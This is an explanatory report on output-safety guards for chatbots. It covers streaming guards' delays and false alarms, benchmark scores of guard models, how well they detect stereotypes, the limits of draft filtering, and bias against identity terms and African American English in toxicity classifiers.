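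FreoStream adds a second check when the streaming guard flags a token. Another version of the model predicts how the response will continue, reasons about the whole response and judges whether it is safe. The system blocks the response only if both checks find it unsafe. This cut wrongful blocks to 7.2%, while the share of deliberate attacks that succeeded rose only from 12.0% to 12.5%. But the second check runs in parallel and can write up to 1,024 tokens, so harmful text could keep appearing while it reasons unless the system also uses a buffer.

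Repeated testing also makes a safe response more likely to be blocked, because any one of the checks can raise a false alarm. If each of 40 checks had an independent 0.2% chance of wrongly flagging a safe response, the response would have a 7.7% chance of being blocked. In practice the checks are not independent, since they cover much of the same text.

Guards built for complete responses can do especially badly on partial ones. On Yu and colleagues' benchmark, which includes the generator's reasoning as well as its answers, Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged 59.4% of safe responses at some point during streaming, while the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream flagged 12.6%. A guard that works well on complete responses may therefore not work well on fragments.

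### Measured delays

A guard can run alongside the generator without slowing it down if it scores tokens at least as fast as the generator writes them. Kavumba and colleagues timed versions of StreamGuard at 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds per decision. An 8-billion-parameter generator on the same type of processor took 9.8 milliseconds per token, so even the slowest version kept up, though narrowly.

HaloGuard 2.0 took 22.2 milliseconds to score each token of a single response. That is fast enough for a generator writing 40 tokens a second, but not for the one that Kavumba and colleagues used. With 64 responses at once, scoring one token from each took 23.7 milliseconds. That works out to 0.37 milliseconds of computing time per response, but each user's token is still delayed by the full 23.7 milliseconds.

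On a personal computer, the guard and the generator may have to share one processor. Zibakhsh and colleagues found that a separate guard of the same size as the generator added 84% to 89% to the time per token. At the speeds they measured, a 400-token response would take about 2.2 seconds instead of 1.2. They also built a guard called ToRA that reuses the generator's weights and stored calculations, and it added no more than 4%. ToRA caught 83.6% of unsafe responses with 5% false alarms, almost as many as the separate guard. But a developer needs access to the generator's weights to use ToRA.

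Delays are longer in some complete systems. NVIDIA reports that the first layer of its guardrails added about half a second on average, and that adding more layers gradually reduced output from 112.9 to 98.7 tokens a second. Those layers also check for attacks and unwanted topics, so testing the output accounts for only part of the delay.

Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* (June 2026) timed guards from several companies under similar conditions. Artificial Analysis worked in partnership with Nvidia, which sells guard models and had several in the comparison, but says it conducted the analysis independently. Each guard classified 450 prompts, one at a time, and was timed until it finished its answer. Most guards ran on the same class of processor, but OpenAI's moderation service was timed over the company's public interface.

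Artificial Analysis tested guards only on users' prompts, with the response left blank. Its timings can help a developer choose a guard for prompts, but they don't show how long a guard takes to check a 400-token response or how soon it reacts to harm in a streamed response. Artificial Analysis also notes that output checks may require buffering.

### Bias that appears only at the end

Some forms of bias are probably harder to catch during streaming than dangerous instructions are. This is an inference from how the guards work, since the streaming results above measure harm in general. SentGuard's standard mentions bias and stereotypes, but groups them with insults, threats and extremism in a broad category of "unethical acts".

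Token-level training assumes that harm starts at a particular token, which isn't true of a biased omission. If a chatbot says that a family is a man and a woman who marry and have children, its next sentence might add that many families have two mothers or two fathers, so a guard cannot detect the omission until the response ends. Similarly, a comparison of two religions might describe the achievements of one and then the crimes of the other. Each sentence could be accurate, and the slant would become clear only when the response ended without mentioning the first religion's crimes or the second's achievements.

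Sentence buffering does not solve this. The guard checks all the text so far, so only its last check covers the complete response, and by then the system has released everything except the last chunk.

Stopping early can also make a fair response worse. Hu and colleagues' filter flagged a good rebuttal of a stereotype about Hindus. If a chatbot repeated a stereotype before rebutting it, a token-level guard might stop the response too soon, and the user would see the stereotype without the rebuttal.

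A forecasting guard might block a harmless story because other models tend to write violent ones from the same opening. For example, GPT-3 continued "Two Muslims walked into a" with violence 66 times out of 100. If the forecasting guard learned from continuations like these, and the scoring guard marked the violent ones as harmful, the opening words alone would have a risk of about 0.66. The forecasting guard would also miss polite stereotypes if the scoring guard missed them.

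A developer who is worried about bias has good reason to test the complete response before showing any of it, at least for short answers on sensitive subjects. At 40 tokens a second, an 80-token answer about the side effects of PrEP would take two seconds to generate. For longer answers, the developer could show each sentence once it passes a check, then test the whole response at the end and add a correction if it is one-sided. The correction would not undo the user's first impression, but it would show them what was missing.

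## What the tests catch and miss in a single response

### Early reductions in unsafe text

Output tests can remove a large share of openly unsafe text. Google measured this for LaMDA using 1,458 held-out turns from conversations in which people tried to provoke the chatbot. Several versions of the model answered the same turns, and crowdworkers rated the answers by the two-out-of-three rule Google had used for the training labels. The table gives the results from Thoppilan and colleagues, with the number of unsafe answers calculated from the percentages.

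| Version of LaMDA | Safe answers | Unsafe answers out of 1,458 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters, pre-trained only | 84.8% | 222 |
| 137 billion parameters, pre-trained only | 88.0% | 175 |
| 2 billion parameters, finished system | 93.8% | 90 |
| 137 billion parameters, fine-tuned for safety and quality | 94.6% | 79 |
| 137 billion parameters, finished system | 95.2% | 70 |

The small finished system was safer than the large model without fine-tuning, so fine-tuning improved safety more than a nearly seventyfold increase in size did. The output test accounts for only part of the gain, because Google had also retrained the generator on conversations that had passed its classifiers.

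Some improvements are easy to see. When a user asked which essential oils to use for a kidney infection, the pre-trained model answered "Uranium", while the finished system told the user to see a doctor. Subtler problems remained in answers that contained nothing rude or dangerous for a safety classifier to detect. The finished system said that two men should be able to marry and have the same "federal rights" as a man and a woman, which takes a side on a disputed question and seems to assume that the user is American. In another conversation, LaMDA played Mount Everest and called Edmund Hillary "the first person", leaving out Tenzing Norgay, the Nepali Sherpa who reached the summit with him. Thoppilan and colleagues suggest that this omission could be an example of bias.

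An experiment at DeepMind measured the effect of filtering more cleanly, because the generator stayed the same. Welbl and colleagues had a model with 1.4 billion parameters write up to four drafts of each response. The system delivered the first draft with a toxicity score below 0.01, or the lowest-scoring draft if all four failed. The filter that scored the drafts was a version of BERT fine-tuned on online comments. The researchers measured the results with a different classifier, Perspective API, rather than with the filter's own scores.

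They collected 25 short continuations of each prompt and counted how often at least one of the 25 was probably toxic.

| Prompt | Chance of at least one toxic text, no filter | Chance with up to four drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 0.87 | 0.31 |
| Not toxic | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| None | 0.16 | 0.01 |

A user normally reads one response, not 25, so these figures make toxic text look more common than it would seem in use. If every prompt carried the same risk p per text, the chance of at least one toxic text would be:

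1 − (1 − p)²⁵

On that assumption, filtering cut the risk per text from about 7.8% to 1.5% on toxic prompts and from about 2.3% to 0.2% on the others. The conversion is rough because real prompts vary, but the reduction is still large. Filtering also beat steering the model's internal state away from toxic language as it writes, which alone left a 0.76 chance of at least one toxic text on toxic prompts.

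Human raters confirmed that the methods made the text less toxic and found it about as grammatical, comprehensible and relevant to the prompt as before. The automatic scores have flaws, however. The researchers cut off each continuation after 20 tokens, so a longer word could be shortened to "ass" and trigger the classifier. More importantly, the measure of toxicity excluded stereotypes, so the experiment provides good evidence about abuse but almost none about politely worded bias.

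### How current guards score

Guard models have improved since then. The next table shows F1 scores (0 to 100) from a comparison Lenin and colleagues published in November 2026. HarmBench contains answers to harmful requests, and SafeRLHF contains questions and answers with human safety labels. XSTest-Response contains answers to questions that often sound dangerous but are harmless, and WildGuardTest mixes ordinary conversations with deliberate attacks. The average also includes two other benchmarks, BeaverTails and Aegis 2.0. ShieldGemma is Google's guard model, and Qwen3Guard-Gen is the version of Qwen3Guard that reads complete responses.

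| Guard | Parameters | HarmBench | SafeRLHF | XSTest-Response | WildGuardTest | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma | 27 billion | 62.9 | 52.6 | 83.0 | 52.4 | 65.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | 84.5 | 45.2 | 89.8 | 69.5 | 70.5 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 20 billion | 88.2 | 63.8 | 93.8 | 80.7 | 80.9 |
| Shieldstral | 3 billion | 87.0 | 62.0 | 93.5 | 80.4 | 82.5 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 4 billion | 86.7 | 69.8 | 92.7 | 79.5 | 83.6 |
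| HaloGuard 2.0 | 0.8 billion | 96.4 | 81.7 | 85.4 | 71.9 | 83.6 |

HaloGuard 2.0 ties for the best average, but its developers built part of its training data around mistakes on these same benchmarks. No guard leads on all the benchmarks. HaloGuard 2.0 is far ahead on SafeRLHF but well behind on WildGuardTest, so a developer choosing a guard should give more weight to the benchmark most like their service than to the average.

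HaloGuard 2.0, at the top of this table, missed 19.5% of the unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 14.3% of the safe ones across all 12,347 responses. Of the responses it flagged, 84.1% were unsafe, but that share is high partly because nearly half of all the responses were unsafe. With the same error rates in a service where 2% of responses are unsafe, only about 10% of flagged responses would be unsafe. Ordinary responses would probably cause fewer false alarms than these benchmarks do, since many of the safe responses in them discuss dangerous subjects.

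Scores for checking requests can also be much higher than scores for checking responses. On WildGuardTest, HaloGuard 1.0 reached an F1 of 95.9 on requests, while HaloGuard 2.0, with a model of the same size, reached 71.9 on responses. According to Lenin and colleagues, the benchmark's attacks are easy to recognise, but its harmful responses are not. If a company advertises a single "safety score" for its guard, that score may be for checking requests, the easier task.

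Performance also depends on the language. A multilingual version of HaloGuard 2.0 scored 87.1 on English responses, 73.9 on Thai and 64.2 on Hindi. It missed 22.2% of the harmful responses in Hindi, compared with 4.6% in English.

All of these scores combine many kinds of harm, so a guard could miss every politely worded stereotype and still score well on a benchmark that is mainly dangerous instructions and abuse.

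### Abuse is easier to detect than stereotypes

*Evaluating LLMs for Detecting Demographic-Targeted Social Bias* (Majumdar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) directly tested how well language models detect bias. The researchers combined 46,781 English texts from twelve datasets and labelled which of nine characteristics, such as gender, religion or disability, each biased text targeted. The datasets used different categories, so the researchers wrote common rules, such as counting bias against Jewish people as targeting both race and religion.

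The researchers gave Llama Guard 3 a written policy on bias and ten similar labeled examples for each text. They compared it with Llama 3.1 70B, a general-purpose model given the same policy and examples, and with DeBERTa, a much smaller model that they fine-tuned on about half the texts. They then removed 3,657 test texts that closely resembled training texts.

The table shows F1 scores for deciding whether a text was biased at all. A score of 0 means the detector caught no biased texts.

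| Dataset | Type of text | Llama Guard 3 | Llama 3.1 70B | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | Hate and abuse | 90 | 92 | 91 |
| ToxiGen | Toxic text written by AI | 84 | 82 | 83 |
| RedditBias | Stereotypes | 67 | 80 | 85 |
| StereoSet | Stereotypes | 36 | 76 | 77 |
| BBQ | Stereotypes | 17 | 74 | 95 |
| BEC-Pro | Gender and occupation | 0 | 92 | 100 |

The three models detect open hate about equally well. Llama Guard 3 is slightly ahead on ToxiGen, the dataset most like a chatbot's output because an AI model wrote the text. But its score drops sharply on stereotypes, and it caught nothing in BEC-Pro, which covers the same kind of bias that LaMDA showed when it suggested that a woman become a nurse.

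The failure comes partly from Llama Guard 3's training, which had evidently prepared it to detect abuse. It missed bias although Meta's description of the hate category mentions negative stereotypes and Majumdar and colleagues also supplied a policy on bias. Labelled examples raised its F1 over all the datasets from 69 to 75, but nearly all of that gain came from the first five examples.

Fine-tuning on the right kind of text narrows the gap, even for small, fast models. DeBERTa had an overall F1 of 94 and took about a tenth of a second per text. RoBERTa-base, which has only 125 million parameters, had an overall F1 of 92 and took 13 milliseconds. A developer who wants to block stereotypes could run a small bias detector beside a general guard with little extra delay or computation.

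The overall F1 scores can be misleading, though, because about 70% of the texts were biased, so a detector that flagged everything would have an F1 of about 82. This makes some of the general-purpose models look much better than they are. Llama 3.1 8B, without examples, had an F1 of 84 but wrongly flagged 69% of the unbiased texts. Llama Guard 3, with ten examples, wrongly flagged 19% of them, but its F1 was 75 because it missed 36% of the biased texts.

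DeBERTa missed only 4.7% of the biased texts but wrongly flagged 22.5% of the unbiased ones. Some of the unbiased texts report a stereotype in order to object to it, such as a complaint that people "think every black person is a criminal", and a detector can easily misclassify these as biased. Although a 22.5% error rate would be far too high for a chatbot's ordinary responses, those are usually easier to classify.

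Part of DeBERTa's balance between misses and false alarms comes from the way the researchers weighted its training errors. For each text and characteristic, the loss was:

loss = −w [ α y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ]

Here y is 1 if the text targets the characteristic and 0 if not, and p is the probability the model gives to "yes". The weight α balances the characteristics, since some are rare in the data, and w corrects for the unequal numbers of biased and unbiased texts. With the weights, DeBERTa's misses fell from 7.5% to 4.7% and its false alarms rose from 20.3% to 22.5%, which is a good trade. For GPT-2-large, an older model, misses fell from 11.0% to 2.9%, but false alarms rose from 29.5% to 55.0%. A developer should check both error rates after this kind of change, because F1 improved for both models even though false alarms rose.

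### From dataset texts to chatbot responses

DeBERTa and GPT-2-XL both scored 100 on BEC-Pro, which suggests that the texts share a pattern that almost any fine-tuned model can learn. DeBERTa's score therefore doesn't prove that a small model can solve the problem of occupational stereotypes. DeBERTa was also trained on texts from the same twelve datasets used to test it. In Fan and colleagues' work on BiasGuard, the ToxiGen classifier lost more than half of its accuracy when it was tested on another dataset, and DeBERTa might do the same.

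The texts also differ from what a chatbot writes. For StereoSet, Majumdar and colleagues joined a short context to a stereotyped sentence, and for BBQ they paired a short scenario with an answer. Other datasets contain social media posts. A chatbot might write four careful paragraphs about careers with one slanted clause in the third, and these results don't show whether DeBERTa would detect it.

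The test is even less able to catch perspectival bias. Its labels record which group a text targets, so a text that calls kidney damage from PrEP "mild" would count as unbiased, as would many definitions and omissions that favour one way of life without mentioning another.

Texts that target several groups at once were still hard, even for the fine-tuned models. About 12% of the biased texts did this, most often combining gender with sexual orientation or with race. Majumdar and colleagues measured the gap by comparing the miss rate for a combination with the miss rates for its parts:

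gap = the larger of | miss rate(A and B) − miss rate(A only) | and | miss rate(A and B) − miss rate(B only) |

For DeBERTa, the gap was about 28 percentage points for gender with sexual orientation and 31 for gender with race. Llama 3.1 70B had smaller gaps of 16 and 9 points when given ten examples, while Llama Guard 3 had gaps of 80 and 72. Fine-tuning a small model is therefore not the best choice for every kind of bias.

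These gaps probably exaggerate the problem for an output test. If a detector recognises a remark about Muslim women as sexist but misses the religious part, it has mislabelled the remark, but the system would still block it. DeBERTa's results on SBIC, a dataset of social media posts, fit this explanation. It had an F1 of over 99 for detecting bias but identified the exact set of targets only 75% of the time. SBIC contributed only biased texts, so that F1 does not reflect false alarms.

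DeBERTa's miss rate also varied by up to 21 percentage points across the nine single characteristics, and models generally did worst on nationality and physical appearance. The datasets are in English and mostly reflect the concerns of richer countries, so these figures may not hold elsewhere.

### When the user's question is polite

*DyMT-ESB* (Hida, Kaneko and colleagues, 2026) tests chatbot responses using 240 stereotypes, 40 each for age, appearance, disability, gender, race and religion. For each stereotype, the language model GPT-4o mini wrote a question on the subject without stating the stereotype, then read the chatbot's answer and wrote a follow-up, continuing for five turns. The chatbot never saw the original stereotype.

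GPT-4o mini also checked every response for direct bias, such as endorsing a claim that a group is inferior, and for implicit bias, where a response makes a stereotype seem normal or justified without stating it. A response that mentioned a stereotype to reject it counted as unbiased.

All six chatbots gave some biased responses. The table shows how often three of them did so at least once. In the neutral version, the instructions to GPT-4o mini described the task as a safety assessment. In the indirect version, the instructions were to bring out subtle bias through socially plausible questions.

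| Chatbot | One direct question about the stereotype | Five turns, neutral version | Five turns, indirect version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 3.3% | 16.3% | 23.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 12.9% | 14.6% | 22.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.2% | 11.7% | 25.8% |

A five-turn conversation gives the chatbot five chances to give a biased response, so the higher figures do not prove that conversation makes it more biased. If Llama had a 4.2% chance of giving a biased response on each turn, independently of the others, about 19% of five-turn conversations would contain one, which is almost exactly Llama's average over the two versions. Hida and colleagues also found that the rate per turn fluctuated without rising steadily. They still recommend longer tests, because 8 to 11% of ten-turn conversations had their first biased response after turn five.

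The researchers then applied ShieldGemma to the finished conversations. They counted a turn as blocked if its question or response scored at least 0.5, and counted every later turn as blocked too. They did the same for FairMT-Bench, an older benchmark with scripted questions, some of which give the chatbot stereotyped misinformation. ShieldGemma had blocked a large share of those conversations by the fifth turn. It blocked fewer of the new conversations, and some that it let through contained biased responses.

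This probably resembles what happens when an ordinary user asks a polite question and gets a polite but biased answer. The scripted conversations contained offensive questions that ShieldGemma could react to, but the new ones mostly did not. A developer who had tested the guard only on the scripts would have overestimated its protection against bias, because it could block a hostile question without detecting bias in the response.

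The guard, ShieldGemma, may have been right to let some of the responses through. GPT-4o mini, which judged the responses, was given the stereotype to look for, while ShieldGemma was given only the question and the response. A remark that seems harmless by itself can look biased to a reader who has the stereotype in mind.

The judge could also be wrong. To check it, three of the researchers labelled 125 responses themselves. They measured agreement with Gwet's AC1, which corrects for chance and works better than some alternatives when one label is rare. Agreement was 0.76 among the three researchers and 0.70 between their majority label and the judge's. That is reasonable, but most responses were unbiased, so even if the judge rarely mislabelled an unbiased response, those mistakes could make up a noticeable share of the responses it labelled biased.

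A better guard might also have caught more biased responses. ShieldGemma has the lowest average in the table of guard scores above, and Hida and colleagues applied it at only one threshold. The chatbots were fairly small or old by the standards of late 2026, and the questions were designed to elicit stereotypes. The experiment is therefore good evidence that biased responses can pass a guard, but it doesn't reliably indicate how often this happens in ordinary use.

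### Failures nobody thought to provoke

Keeling worries that labellers will think of only some of the ways a chatbot can go wrong, and this problem affects testing as well as training. LaMDA's test turns came from the same provocative conversations as much of its training data, so the 95.2% safety score covers only the kinds of trouble the participants thought of. A question that none of them thought of would be missing from both the classifier's training examples and the test.

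Rare failures would be easy to miss even if people asked questions at random. The chance that a failure with probability r never appears in n turns is:

(1 − r)ⁿ

If a failure happens once in 100,000 turns, there is about a 62% chance that it will never appear in 48,000 turns, roughly the number Google collected for safety training. A service that writes 100,000 responses a day would produce that failure about once a day.

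More conversations would reduce this risk, but would not help much when participants share a blind spot. LaMDA's participants all came from the United States. Few would have thought to ask, as Keeling's imagined teenager does, what it means for a boyfriend's family to suggest *nikah*, so another 48,000 turns from similar people might not include the question either.

One reply is to have language models write the test questions. Keeling accepts that this could weaken the objection, depending on how well the methods work and whether they suit clinical conversations. DyMT-ESB shows some of the promise of this approach, because nobody had to script each conversation and the follow-up questions responded to what the chatbot had just said. Extending the test from five turns to ten required no new human-written material and exposed biased responses that the shorter version would have missed.

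But people still chose which stereotypes to test. Hida and colleagues covered six categories of stereotypes, taken from an existing benchmark that used earlier lists. They acknowledge that this left out socioeconomic status and bias against combinations of groups. A model that writes thousands of questions about 240 stereotypes tests those thoroughly but may never test others.

The models that generate the questions and grade the answers can also have blind spots. If neither has much information about *nikah*, the first is unlikely to generate a realistic question about it and the second may accept a false answer. A clinic would do better to collect starting points for questions from patients and staff with varied backgrounds, then use a model to produce many versions of each. It would still need people who know the subject to check a sample of the answers.

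Some users also set out to evade a guard, so its results on ordinary conversations can overstate how well it withstands deliberate attempts.

### Why a filter cannot cure semantic haze

Suppose the clinic has a perfect test for false or vague advice about *nikah*. The generator still has to write a good answer for any to pass. If only 2% of its drafts on the subject are accurate, four drafts will include an accurate one for about 8% of requests, and the other 92% will get a refusal. With 16 drafts, 72% will still get a refusal, and the clinic will have paid for many drafts that users never see.

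Choosing among drafts often works well for stereotypes. The generator can usually write a fair answer about careers as well as a biased one, so there is an acceptable draft to select. This does not fix semantic haze, which is a lack of knowledge, because discarding bad drafts does not add knowledge.

A refusal is usually safer than false medical advice, but it leaves the user without an answer. Keeling gives the example of a medical chatbot that is reliable in English but not in Spanish. The developer might detect questions in Spanish and refuse to answer them. This protects Spanish speakers from bad answers but denies them the benefits that English speakers get. If many health services did this, the same groups would repeatedly have less access to information.

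As an output test gets better at detecting vague answers, it could unintentionally cause more refusals for people whose circumstances the pre-training text barely covered. The safety figures would improve, because a refusal contains no false advice. Developers should therefore check how often different kinds of question get a useful answer, as well as how often bad answers get through.

Keeling also argues that semantic haze can be disrespectful. Some patients near the end of life already feel that clinicians ignore or misunderstand them, and transgender and disabled patients may have had similar experiences. A model that only roughly understands their concerns could make them feel unheard again. Replacing its vague answer with "I can't help with that" is unlikely to make them feel much better.

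The missing knowledge has to come from elsewhere, such as further training or a source the system can consult. LaMDA could search for information before finalising an answer. In one conversation, it drafted a claim that the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne had inspired the painter Joan Miró. This was implausible, because Miró's active career began in 1918 and Gascoigne's first solo exhibitions were in the early 1970s. LaMDA searched for the two names, found no support for the claim and replaced it with a fact about Gascoigne's earlier practice of Japanese flower arranging. A filter alone could have blocked the false claim but could not have supplied a replacement.

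Thoppilan and colleagues measured groundedness, which is the share of responses with claims about the world whose claims a known source could support. Fine-tuning the largest pre-trained LaMDA model for safety and quality raised groundedness from 57.9% to 67.9%. Also teaching it to search raised groundedness to 73.2%, but raised the safety score only from 94.6% to 95.2%. Search evidently reduced unsupported claims, which the safety test mostly did not measure.

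It did not completely solve that problem. In another conversation, LaMDA correctly wrote that the cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin never landed on the moon, then a few turns later wrote that he had brought back moon rock. Search also depends on good sources, which may be scarce for the subjects that pre-training covered poorly. For *nikah*, a clinic could commission a short guide from people who know both the custom and the needs of teenagers, and have the chatbot answer from it. The output test could then check the answer against the guide.

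## When the test treats groups and dialects unequally

Some people get more refusals because the generator has no good answer for them, and others because the test makes more mistakes about their group or dialect. A test that makes these mistakes can still look accurate overall, since responses that mention any one group are usually a small part of a service's traffic.

### How identity words and dialect become signs of abuse

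Abusive comments often name minorities, so a classifier trained on them may treat the names themselves as evidence of abuse. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, found this in a classifier they had trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. About 9.6% of comments in their test sample were toxic. If the training comments were similar, Bayes' rule gives the chance that a comment containing the word was toxic:

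P(toxic | "gay") = P("gay" | toxic) × P(toxic) / P("gay") = 0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 ≈ 0.58

The classifier could therefore reduce its loss by raising the score of any comment containing "gay", and early versions gave "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high score. By the same calculation, a comment containing "Muslim" had about a 19% chance of being toxic, and one containing "white" about 12%. The data probably included fewer than 300 harmless comments with the word "gay", too few to correct the mistake.

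Dialect causes a similar problem, but here it comes partly from the raters' own errors. African American English (AAE) is a dialect used by many Black Americans and some other people. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) showed that Perspective API gave "I saw his ass yesterday" a toxicity score of 95% and "I saw him yesterday" a score of 6%, though AAE speakers would understand both as inoffensive.

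Sap and colleagues also trained a classifier on about 25,000 tweets labelled by crowdworkers. It wrongly flagged as offensive 46.3% of the AAE tweets that the crowdworkers considered inoffensive, compared with 9.0% of such tweets in white-aligned English. Yet its accuracy was higher on AAE (94.3% compared with 87.5%), evidently because the crowdworkers had labelled most of the AAE tweets offensive and the classifier usually agreed. A developer who compared only accuracy would have thought the classifier worked better for AAE speakers. The true rate of wrongful flags may be higher than 46.3%, since some of the "offensive" labels were probably mistakes.

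In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained classifiers on five sets of labelled tweets and found systematic racial bias in all of them.

An output test checks the chatbot's words, not the user's, and chatbots mostly write standard English. Dialect therefore matters mainly when the chatbot quotes or edits a user's text, replies in the user's dialect or writes dialogue for a story. Identity words cause problems more often because they appear in ordinary answers about religion, health or history. If the same guard model also checks users' requests, dialect can affect every turn.

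### Four ways to make GPT-2 less toxic

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, tested the effects of using such classifiers to control a generator. (This is a different team from the one that built the 2020 safety layer.) They applied four methods to GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Only filtering is an output test. It generates ten drafts and returns the one that a classifier scores as least toxic. The other three methods change how the model writes. One fine-tunes it on non-toxic comments, PPLM adjusts its internal state as it writes, and GeDi combines its word probabilities with those of a smaller model.

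The researchers first measured perplexity, which is higher when a model finds a text less probable:

perplexity = e^(loss per token)

Perplexity is e raised to the loss per token, which is the average of −ln P over the tokens in the text. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned a minority identity. Unmodified GPT-2's perplexity was already about three times as high on AAE as on white-aligned English, and the strongest setting of GeDi raised that ratio to almost 400. Xu and colleagues left filtering out of these measurements because it acts only on finished drafts, so the perplexity results don't apply to output tests.

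Their human ratings do cover filtering. The researchers gave each version of the model the first halves of 50 tweets in each dialect and had it continue each one for 30 tokens. Three crowdworkers then compared each continuation with one from unmodified GPT-2. All four methods made the text less toxic, but ratings for topic, fluency and style were consistently lower when the prompt was in AAE. All the modified versions tended to change the subject on these prompts.

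Filtering can produce this result if the classifier treats AAE as toxic. A draft that continues in the dialect will then score badly, and the system will choose one that has moved away from it. GPT-2 also rarely wrote a harmless continuation of a toxic prompt, so the filter often had few good drafts to choose from. The sample was small, at 50 prompts per dialect. A modern generator would offer better drafts, but a biased classifier would still prefer the wrong ones.

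Xu and colleagues warn that speakers of African American English may have to switch to standard English to get good service. They also mention Zo, a Microsoft chatbot that could discuss Christianity but not Islam. A Muslim user would probably have found that more insulting than an ordinary technical failure.

Welbl and colleagues found that as a generator improves, mistakes about identity can make up a larger share of the texts flagged. They trained one model only on text that Perspective API had given a toxicity score of 0.05 or less. Of this model's texts that still scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay", compared with 4.1% for the standard model. Only 0.7% of all the standard model's texts contained the word. As a rough check, one of the researchers read 50 continuations and judged 32% false positives, 34% toxic and the rest unclear.

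The 30.2% comes from filtering the training data, so it doesn't measure the effect of an output test. The most likely explanation for the figure is that real abuse became rarer while the classifier kept making the same mistakes about identity; it doesn't show that the model wrote about gay people more often. Those mistakes could cause the same problem in an output test if the generator rarely produces abuse.

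A biased classifier can also distort measurements of a language model's bias. Perspective scored 27.9% of AAE tweets above 0.5 for toxicity, compared with 15.4% of white-aligned English tweets. When Welbl and colleagues used such tweets as prompts, Perspective also rated the standard model's continuations of AAE as more toxic. Human raters gave the two sets of continuations almost the same average toxicity, 0.11 for AAE and 0.10 for white-aligned English on a scale from 0 to 1.

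### Why a small rise in loss does not show that a filter is fair

A developer might try to check a filter for bias by measuring how much it raises the loss on texts about each group. Welbl and colleagues proved that this can miss even extreme bias. Suppose a system keeps generating drafts until the filter accepts one. The probability that it delivers a particular text x is:

p_filtered(x) = p(x) × c(x) / Z

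Here p(x) is the probability that the generator writes x, c(x) is the probability that the filter accepts it, and Z is the average acceptance rate over everything the generator writes. Z cannot be more than 1. If the filter accepts every text with a probability of at least ε, then p_filtered(x) is at least ε × p(x). Taking the negative logarithm and dividing by the number of tokens, n, gives:

increase in loss per token ≤ −ln(ε) / n

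With ε = 0.25 and n = 100, the limit is 1.386 / 100, or about 0.014. The standard model in the study had a loss of about 2.4 per token, so an increase of 0.014 is less than 1%.

The effect on users could be much larger. For example, suppose a generator writes 100-token biographies, half of them about women, and the filter accepts every biography of a man but only a quarter of those of women. The average acceptance rate is then 62.5%, and women's share of the delivered biographies falls from 50% to 20%. Yet the loss per token rises by only 0.009 on biographies of women and falls by 0.005 on those of men.

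The numbers are so small because the filter makes one decision about a whole text, while the loss averages the effect of that decision over every token. For a 1,000-token text, the limit falls to 0.0014. If a filter accepted flagged texts only once in 100 million attempts, users would almost never see them, but the loss on a 100-token text would rise by at most 0.18 per token.

When Welbl and colleagues applied a filter that picks the best of four drafts, their upper estimates of the increase in loss were between 0.09 and 0.13 for texts about actors of each gender and texts about four ethnic groups. They warn against reading these small, similar figures as proof of fairness, since a large difference between groups is evidence of bias but a small one doesn't rule it out.

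These figures also shouldn't be compared with those for PPLM, whose 4.3-fold increase in perplexity equals an extra loss of about 1.46 per token. Filtering would look far fairer, but mainly because the measure barely captures its effects. To measure those effects, developers have to count which responses the filter rejects.

### The same sentence about seven groups

Recent tests give a more mixed picture than the early studies. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, instructed four general-purpose language models to act as hate speech classifiers in September 2026. GOV.UK Chat's output test works in a similar way. Their test set, HateCheck, includes 421 sentence templates, each filled in with seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Wang and Song calculated each group's excess error:

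excess error = average over templates of (error for this group − average error for the other six)

Because the sentences differ only in the group they name, this separates the effect of the name from the effect of the wording.

On identical templates, GLM-5.3-Flash's excess of false positives about Black people was 3.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.2 to 7.8. That is three or four sentences, since there were only 96 harmless templates. The gap looked larger across all harmless statements, where the model wrongly flagged 10.4% of those about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. But eight of its 13 false positives about Black people were reclaimed slurs, former insults that members of a group now use among themselves, and HateCheck includes these only for some groups. Most other gaps in false positives disappeared on identical templates.

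This is an improvement on a classifier that flagged "I am a gay man", but the models tested were large and general-purpose, and the result may not apply to a small guard trained on online comments. The errors on reclaimed slurs also matter, even if identity words alone don't cause them, because a guard that checks users' messages could block someone for talking normally with friends.

The case for allowing reclaimed slurs in a chatbot's own responses is weaker. Welbl and colleagues argue that a language model has no identity and so should not use them, even if members of the group can. They accept that some applications need a different rule. Helping a Black novelist edit dialogue is probably one of them.

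Missed hate was a more persistent problem. On identical templates, Hy4 Preview missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than those about other groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed them 4.4 points more often. Hy4 treated "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike, but treated the same sentence about trans people as hate speech. All four models had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and harmless texts) of at least 95%, so these differences were not visible in the overall score.

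A written definition did not solve the problem. Wang and Song added HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic. The gaps for women fell to 6.7 and 2.6 points, but the drops could be due to chance. The definition did not mention immigrants, and Hy4's excess misses for them rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. Developers who write their own policy should therefore list every group they want to protect, then test whether the model protects them.

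Some errors affected all groups about equally. MiniMax M3.1 Flash wrongly flagged 27 of 173 statements that quoted hate speech to challenge it.

### Five dialects and three image filters

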